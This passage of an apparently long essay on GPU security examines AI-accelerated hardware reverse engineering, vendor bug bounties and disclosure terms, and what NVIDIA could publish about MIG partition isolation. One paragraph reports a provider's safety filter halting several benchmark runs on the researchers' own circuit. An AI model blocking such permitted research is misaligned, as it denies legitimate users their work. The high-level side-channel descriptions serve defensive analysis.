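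Neither ProcReverser nor HWRE-Bench covers a GPU. The nearest equivalent is Wang, Zhou and colleagues' automated process for mapping GPU caches, but it runs a fixed set of tests and can't design new ones. GPUs also run thousands of threads at once, which makes timings harder to interpret, so the CPU results may not apply to GPUs.

### Who gains when the work gets cheaper

If AI made everyone ten times faster, Anderson's model suggests that attackers would gain at first. Suppose a chip has had 1,000 hours of effective testing when the new tools arrive. The attackers' success rate immediately rises from k/1,000 to k/100. Testers would then need 900 hours with the new tools to bring it back down:

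10k / (1,000 + 10 × 900) = k / 1,000.

The attackers' advantage lasts longer if testers are slow to adopt the tools or the vendor is slow to fix the flaws they find. For a hardware flaw that nobody can fix or avoid, the advantage lasts until customers replace the chip.

Publishing the documentation for a chip already on sale would have a similar effect. In the example where secrecy slows both sides fivefold, the attackers' rate would jump from k/1,400 to k/280, because secrecy slowed the earlier testing but would no longer slow the attackers. Outsiders would need another 720 hours of testing to bring the rate down to k/1,000.

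Defenders have a better chance with chips that are not yet on sale. NVIDIA's engineers can run AI tools on the complete design without reconstructing it, and can still change the circuits, while attackers have to wait for the product. This advantage depends on NVIDIA using the time before launch to find and fix flaws, and the company may prefer to launch sooner.

Errors are also a bigger problem for defenders, because an AI system's wrong description of a cache may lead them to overlook a leak, whereas an attacker who relies on it loses some time. A success rate of 81% is therefore more useful for finding attacks than for showing that a chip is safe. However, cheap tests would let small research groups repeat their work on every new generation and on many more cards, which few of them can afford now.

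Safety filters may slow honest researchers more than attackers. In HWRE-Bench, the provider's filter stopped seven of GPT-6.1-sol's 44 runs at finding planted defects, even though the researchers had designed the circuit themselves. No filter stopped any run by the other agent, DeepSeek-flash. An attacker can use the less restricted model but may get worse performance, since DeepSeek-flash passed less often in comparable tests and needed four to five times as many steps.

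Zhou and colleagues argue that measuring how much effort reverse engineering takes helps defenders more than attackers, because chip designers learn which protections still work. That is a reasonable defence of publishing a benchmark, but the tools themselves could still help attackers more than defenders.

Faster reverse engineering also makes secrecy less important. If AI reduced both slowdowns to 1.5-fold, the attackers' success rate in the example with 100 insider hours and 900 outsider hours would be k/1,050, compared with k/1,000 if the documentation were public. Withholding the documentation would then provide very little protection and do much less to hide flaws from researchers.

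## What vendors could give outside researchers

Most chip and cloud companies invite outsiders to report flaws. Some run a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports. Others run a vulnerability disclosure programme, which accepts reports without paying. The terms of these programmes affect whether researchers have a reason to study particular hardware and whether they can publish what they find.

### What the current programmes cover

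NVIDIA runs a public bug bounty on Intigriti, a platform that connects companies with security researchers. As of November 2026, it covers the CUDA Toolkit, which developers use to build GPU programs, and the Container Toolkit, which lets packaged programs use a GPU. Rewards range from $150 to $15,000. The bounty doesn't cover GPU hardware or attacks that need physical access to the victim's computer.

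NVIDIA wants proof that a bug lets an attacker run code with higher privileges, for example as an administrator. The GPU Rowhammer attacks did this through the card's memory, so they probably would not count as flaws in either toolkit.

A separate disclosure programme covers all of NVIDIA's products, including GPUs, but pays nothing. Under both programmes, researchers need NVIDIA's written permission to publish a flaw, which is stricter than ordinary coordinated disclosure.

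NVIDIA may rarely use the veto. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) describe a leak between MIG partitions that they reported on 30 June 2025. NVIDIA asked for a three-month embargo and lifted it on 13 October. But they reported the leak two weeks before Intigriti announced the new programmes, so the case is weak evidence of how NVIDIA applies the current terms.

NVIDIA may also be privately paying some people who find hardware flaws. *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program* (Barlow, 2025) announced plans for two private bounties, one of them for "core AI elements". In August 2026, NVIDIA still wrote on its product security page that it had no bug bounty.

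AMD pays up to $30,000 for reports of hardware flaws. Its list of eligible products includes the Radeon RX 9000 gaming cards but not Instinct, its line of data-centre accelerators, although AMD provides security support for Instinct under its support policy. Intel pays up to $100,000. Its list names graphics products but not its Gaudi AI accelerators, though the list isn't exhaustive.

Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover almost any cloud product that handles sensitive user data. A leak between two TPU customers would fit that description, although Google names no chips. AWS's only public programme, whose terms are in its *Vulnerability Reporting*, pays nothing. In The Stack's *AWS launches vulnerability disclosure program*, the cloud security researcher Scott Piper hinted that AWS may have a private bounty, because people always say it has no "public" one.

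The terms in this table date from between March 2025 (Google) and November 2026 (NVIDIA's bounty), so some may have changed:

| Programme | Accelerator hardware | Highest listed reward | When researchers may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA bounty | Not included | $15,000 | With written consent |
| NVIDIA disclosure programme | Included | None | With written permission |
| AMD bounty | Radeon RX 9000 listed, Instinct not | $30,000 | With written consent, even if AMD rejects the report |
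| Intel bounty | Graphics listed, Gaudi not named | $100,000 | With written consent |
| Google Cloud bounty | No chips named | $101,010, plus half again for exceptional reports | No condition in these rules |
| AWS disclosure programme | No chips named | None | After a reasonable time for a fix |

AMD's rule on rejected reports can leave a researcher with neither money nor a publication. SC Media's *AMD faces backlash over denied bug bounty and changed disclosure rules* reported on a researcher who found a serious flaw in AMD's software updater. After a 124-day embargo, AMD reportedly refused to pay a $10,000 reward because the type of attack was out of scope.

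AWS also explains when it creates CVE entries. The flaw must be at least moderately severe, and it must either give customers something to do or assess or be likely to become public. If AWS quietly fixed a Trainium flaw that nobody else knew about, the flaw would probably never appear in the CVE catalogue.

### Permission to investigate

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. AMD, Intel and AWS each offer one. NVIDIA states only that it doesn't consider testing under the terms of its unpaid programme to be unauthorised, and the terms of its paid bounty don't include that statement.

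AWS makes the broadest promise. It won't take legal action over good-faith research even if the researcher bypasses technical protections, and if someone else sues the researcher, it will make it known that the research was in good faith. In return, researchers must report a suspected flaw within 72 hours and stay out of other customers' accounts.

AMD and Intel can't authorise tests on another company's machines, and NVIDIA tells researchers not to test systems that it doesn't own, operate or explicitly authorise. Someone who rents a GPU may therefore need permission from both the chipmaker and the cloud company. Permission is simpler for TPUs and Trainium, because the company that designed the chip usually also owns the machine.

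Software licences often forbid reverse engineering, which can be a further obstacle. The *Terms and Conditions* for Apple's bounty allow participants to decompile, decrypt and modify Apple's software despite its licences, as long as they act in good faith and intend to report what they find. GPU makers could give researchers the same permission for their drivers and firmware.

Such a clause would reveal nothing about the hardware, and it would hardly help criminals, who ignore licences anyway. How much research it would allow is difficult to estimate, because projects are not published when a university's lawyers stop them.

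### Lending researchers the hardware

Sometimes researchers lack hardware rather than documentation. AMD's MI300X accelerator has a partitioning feature similar to MIG. Gu, Levine and colleagues suspected that it might have a similar leak, but they had no AMD GPU to test, so they could only send AMD their findings about NVIDIA. If AMD had lent them an accelerator, they may have been able to check.

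AMD and Intel normally expect researchers to get their own hardware, but Intel has made exceptions. Through Project Circuit Breaker, Intel gave 20 researchers computers with its Core i7 processors. The programme also included training and contact with Intel's engineers. According to ITPro's *Intel expands its bug bounty program with Project Circuit Breaker*, the programme covered GPUs too and offered chances to examine products before release, when Intel could still change the circuits. Intel's general bounty terms exclude unreleased products.

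When researchers can only rent a chip, a cloud company can lend them a machine that no other customer uses. *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google and Amazon did this for a group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. The group wanted to know whether one cloud customer could steal another's data through known weaknesses in older Intel CPUs. Because the researchers had the machines to themselves, the only customer data they could expose was their own.

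The companies told the researchers almost nothing about their systems, but they did confirm that these dedicated machines had the same configuration as shared ones. Without that assurance, the researchers could not have been sure that their results applied to ordinary customers.

On Google's cloud, the researchers stole a web server's private key from another virtual machine on the same computer. On Amazon's cloud, additional defences limited them to less sensitive data about the host. The researchers encouraged Amazon to publish the details of one of these defences, because they could not tell whether it protected all of the other customers' memory.

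SecurityWeek reported that Google paid the group $151,515, which is the $101,010 maximum multiplied by 1.5 because the report included a root-cause analysis and a proposed fix. According to CyberScoop, both companies patched the flaw. Google said in a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *$150K awarded for L1TF Reloaded exploit that bypasses cloud mitigations* that it had sponsored the machine so that the research could not affect other customers.

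Neither company detected the attacks, which ran for weeks. Both had approved the project, so their security teams may have had less reason to look. The result is still some evidence against relying on a cloud company's monitoring to make up for hardware that outsiders can't check.

The same arrangement would suit TPUs and Trainium. Researchers could run Rowhammer tests on a dedicated machine without endangering anyone's data or worrying that the provider would mistake them for criminals. The provider would lose some rental income and have to fix any flaws the researchers found. It would not have to publish anything about the chip, so researchers would still have to reverse-engineer it, and they could not attach probes.

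### Paying for hardware flaws

NVIDIA could add GPUs to its paid bounty. Intel's experience suggests that researchers use such programmes. ITPro reported that 97 of the 113 flaws outsiders found in Intel's products in 2021 came through Intel's bounty. Some of those researchers would probably have reported their findings anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many flaws they found because of the payments.

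Rewards can also draw researchers to neglected products. For a year from May 2021, Intel's *Bug Bounty Bonus* offered up to $150,000, 1.5 times the company's usual maximum, for new flaws in the hardware and firmware of its Pentium, Celeron and Atom processors. A GPU maker could similarly raise its rewards for each new accelerator during its first months on sale, before many customers depend on it.

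A large company can afford the rewards. MacRumors' *Apple Introduces $2M Bug Bounty for Spyware-Level Exploits* (2025) reported that Apple had paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers since 2020, or about $44,000 each. Checking reports may be the greater burden. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reported that Apple, which relied mainly on people to check reports, limited submissions in 2026 because it had received too many poor ones written by AI.

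Hardware reports could take longer to check, because an engineer may need the same model of card and days of testing. AMD requires a working demonstration, which should keep out many of the worst reports.

A bounty pays only after a researcher succeeds, so research grants and cloud credits are better for funding months of reverse engineering that might lead nowhere. A bounty also requires the company and the researcher to agree on what counts as a flaw. NVIDIA doesn't consider the shared access counters in the GH200 a security issue, so a hardware bounty might have paid nothing for the *PAGE404* attack. To avoid such disputes, NVIDIA would have to publish what its partitions do and don't isolate.

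### A two-page statement for a partitioned GPU

NVIDIA already lists the parts of the memory system that each MIG partition has to itself, including its portion of the L2 cache, the memory controllers and the connections between them. It could also list the parts that partitions share.

In its bounty rules for the Container Toolkit, NVIDIA warns researchers that "GPUs are not namespace-aware". Linux keeps containers, which are software packages, apart by giving each its own view of the system, and GPUs don't recognise this separation. NVIDIA adds that the toolkit doesn't claim to hide the GPU's state from containers with access to it. Researchers who read this know not to report leaks of that state, and customers know not to rely on containers to prevent them.

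The first page of a statement for MIG could be a table. This version uses only facts that are now public, and NVIDIA's engineers could presumably add to it:

| Part of the system | What the statement would tell customers | How outsiders learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiprocessors, memory controllers and L2 cache storage | Separate for each partition | NVIDIA's documents |
| Last-level TLB (A30 and A100) | All partitions share it | Reverse engineering, reported to NVIDIA in 2022 |
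| Connection to the CPU | All partitions share it, so heavy traffic can delay others | A covert channel published in 2024 |
| Memory barriers (H100) | A barrier in one partition can slow some memory reads in others | Profiling and timing, reported to NVIDIA in 2025 |
| Access counters (GH200) | All partitions share one pool of 256 | Reverse engineering, published in 2026 |
| Driver (GH200) | Partitions under one operating system share it, so page migrations can delay each other | Timing, published in 2026 |

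The second page would specify the GPU models and driver versions, what the hardware erases between tenants, and which leaks NVIDIA would treat as vulnerabilities. It would also say whether customers can combine partitions with confidential computing. A user asked about this on NVIDIA's forum, in *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, after noticing that a newer white paper omitted the combination an early one had included. When Gu, Levine and colleagues wrote their paper, NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that supported the combination.

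Of the disclosures in the table, the one about the TLB would have saved the most work. Zhang and colleagues had to reconstruct the GPU's page tables before they could learn that MIG partitions shared the TLB. NVIDIA could have disclosed this when it launched MIG.

The researchers would still have needed to work out how the TLB chooses which entries to replace, and to measure how much information it leaks. In a preliminary test, they used the leak to identify which of six machine-learning frameworks was running in another partition, and were right every time. They also built and tested a defence, which NVIDIA or a cloud company could have considered years earlier.

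Other researchers were relying on NVIDIA's incomplete list in the meantime. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) studied leaks between GPUs and suggested MIG as a possible defence, repeating the list of resources that MIG separates. The suggestion was reasonable because MIG does block many attacks on shared caches, but readers could not have known that MIG instances still shared a TLB.

*Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the finding that MIG doesn't divide the last-level TLB to "prior work" by outsiders, even though one co-author was at NVIDIA and may well have known it already. The paper is about efficiency, so customers who care only about speed would also benefit if NVIDIA documented this.

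On its acknowledgements page, NVIDIA thanks Zhenkai Zhang, first author on the TLB study, but gives no CVE number and doesn't explain what he reported. A customer reading it would not learn that the partitions share anything.

A list of shared parts alone would not have revealed the memory-barrier leak. A barrier is an instruction that makes earlier memory operations take effect before later ones. The H100's L2 cache has separate storage for each partition, and Gu, Levine and colleagues confirmed that one partition can't push out another's data. But barriers from one partition also reach the others' parts of the cache.

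They found this with NVIDIA's own profiler, which reports what the hardware does while a program runs. In one partition, they ran a program that only counted, so it should have sent almost no requests to the L2 cache. Ordinary reads and writes in another partition had no effect, but when they launched GPU programs there, the profiler reported many more cache requests for the counting program.

Cloud companies often disable the profiler for tenants, but an attacker can still tell when a victim launches a GPU program. Launching one triggers a barrier, which the attacker can detect by timing a particular type of memory read. Researchers used the pattern of launches to identify language models and estimate the length of their inputs and outputs.

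NVIDIA could have run the same test with its own profiler. A good statement would therefore list the operations that affect other partitions, as well as the parts that partitions share. Even NVIDIA's engineers might miss something, so researchers would still need to check the list.

The statement would take NVIDIA a little engineering time and possibly lose it some sales, because reporting "shared" looks bad when a competitor discloses nothing. Customers could also complain if the statement were wrong. Attackers would learn where to look on each new chip, which might save them months. But cloud companies would learn it at the same time and could keep customers who don't trust each other on separate GPUs from the start.

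### Registers, instructions and memory maps

Explaining registers would reveal more of the design, so NVIDIA could document only the fields that the H100's firewall leaves visible in confidential mode, and mark which of them the host can also write to. Reviewers could then tell harmless temperature readings from fields that reveal something about a customer's work.

An attacker who controls the host can already read these fields, and NVIDIA designed confidential computing to withstand this kind of attacker. If explaining the fields were enough to break that protection, customers would have good reason to want to know. NVIDIA might reasonably fix any dangerous fields before publishing an explanation of them.

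A full SASS manual from NVIDIA would let researchers write test programs without first working out how to encode instructions. AMD publishes its instruction sets, so this is evidently practical for a GPU maker. NVIDIA would have to warn customers that SASS changes with every generation.

Releasing the memory map is harder to justify because attackers could use it directly for Rowhammer. But the Toronto group worked out the row layout without it, so withholding the map does little to stop a skilled attacker.

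NVIDIA could instead release a program that tests a customer's own card and reports how many bits flip. This would be more useful to a cloud company than a map, since even cards of the same model differ greatly. But someone could reverse-engineer the program to learn its hammering pattern, so NVIDIA might prefer to give it only to large customers and selected laboratories.

### An unlocked research GPU

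Apple lends security researchers the Security Research Device, an iPhone with special fuse settings. They can run any tool on it and change the core of the operating system without first breaking Apple's protections. Apple lends a limited number each year to people with a record of finding flaws. The loan lasts 12 months and is renewable, and the phone must stay on the researcher's premises.

A research GPU could run modified firmware on its control processors and give researchers access to registers that retail cards hide. It could also report which memory errors ECC has corrected, information that *GPUThor* had to infer from timing.

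NVIDIA already makes test versions of its firmware, so it may have cards similar to research cards in its own laboratories. The main danger is that a stolen card could help attackers study the firmware. Outsiders can also obtain test material. The group that unlocked NVIDIA's mining card did so partly by guessing a test key. NVIDIA would need to make sure that no retail GPU accepts firmware meant for research cards.

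Anyone who uses Apple's device to find or confirm a flaw must report it promptly, and Apple automatically considers the report for a reward. Intel pays nothing for flaws in its open debugging platforms, so a researcher who found one there would presumably have to show that it also affected an ordinary product to earn a reward.

Some researchers rejected Apple's conditions when it introduced the device. ITPro's *Apple’s new iPhone bug-hunting scheme branded a “poison pill”* reported that participants had to keep flaws secret until a date Apple chose, with no upper limit. Under the current bounty terms, researchers lose their reward if they disclose a flaw before Apple releases an update and publishes an advisory.

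Apple's rule on disclosure would be much worse for GPU hardware. No update can repair a memory chip, so a company that copied the rule could require researchers to stay silent indefinitely. A fixed disclosure deadline would protect researchers and still give cloud companies time to change how they share their GPUs.

### Source code and audits

If vendors shared firmware source code with selected reviewers, the reviewers could answer some of the questions that the outside study of the H100 left open, such as whether the GSP rejects commands that arrive in the wrong order.

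Apple has gone further with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run its larger AI models. Apple first gave auditors and selected researchers early access, then opened the same resources to everyone, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. These resources include a detailed security guide, the software for each release and the source code for some important components. The licence limits how people may use the code. Apple also offers up to $1 million for an attack on users' requests.

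Researchers can run this software in a virtual machine on an ordinary Mac, which is good for finding mistakes such as a log that records private data. But the virtual machine doesn't reproduce the timing of the server's caches or the behaviour of its memory, so it would help little in finding most of the leaks that researchers have found in NVIDIA's GPUs. An NVIDIA version would need real hardware as well as a virtual machine.

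An attacker with the firmware source could look for mistakes faster, and competitors could learn from it. If NVIDIA is unwilling to take those risks, it can let an outside firm inspect the code and publish only a summary. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, runs a scheme called SAFE in which approved security firms review a product's firmware and publish a short report. AMD's brief audit of the MI300X was an early attempt to publish such a review for an AI accelerator.

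Customers need to know from a summary which firmware versions the firm examined, how long it spent, whether it had the source code and which problems remained. If the summary also included the firmware's hash, customers could use attestation to check that their GPU was running the reviewed version. Attackers would gain very little from this information.

NVIDIA also has its own testers. Its acknowledgements page lists 14 CVE entries credited to its Offensive Security Research team in one batch from 2025. These entries are evidence that the company looks for flaws and discloses some of them, but they don't show how thoroughly it tests its partitions or memory. An outside firm could examine the test records and report how thorough the testing is without publishing the records.

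*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, concluded that vendors' lack of transparency impedes "systematic evaluation". Audits would help only partly, because each auditing firm sees one vendor's product under terms the vendor has agreed to. Academics comparing chips from several vendors would still need information they could publish.

### Publishing the whole design

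If a design is completely open, anyone can compare experimental results with the circuit description. Researchers could therefore check many of the AI system ProcReverser's answers about the open XuanTie C910, but they had no complete set of reference answers for the commercial SiFive P550.

GPU researchers have no official source to check their findings against. If the design had been public, a student could have corrected the long-standing mistake about the L1 cache in Volta and Turing by reading the code.

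Publication would also help attackers search for flaws without buying a chip, and it would give competitors NVIDIA's most valuable work. The company seems very unlikely to agree to that for a current GPU. It could publish only the parts that enforce isolation, such as the firewall and the logic that divides the L2 cache. These parts may be worth less to competitors than the circuits that make the GPU fast.

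Even then, outsiders would have to trust that the factory had built the published design. They could look for differences by testing the chip, as GPU researchers test chips now, but the published design would tell them what results to expect.
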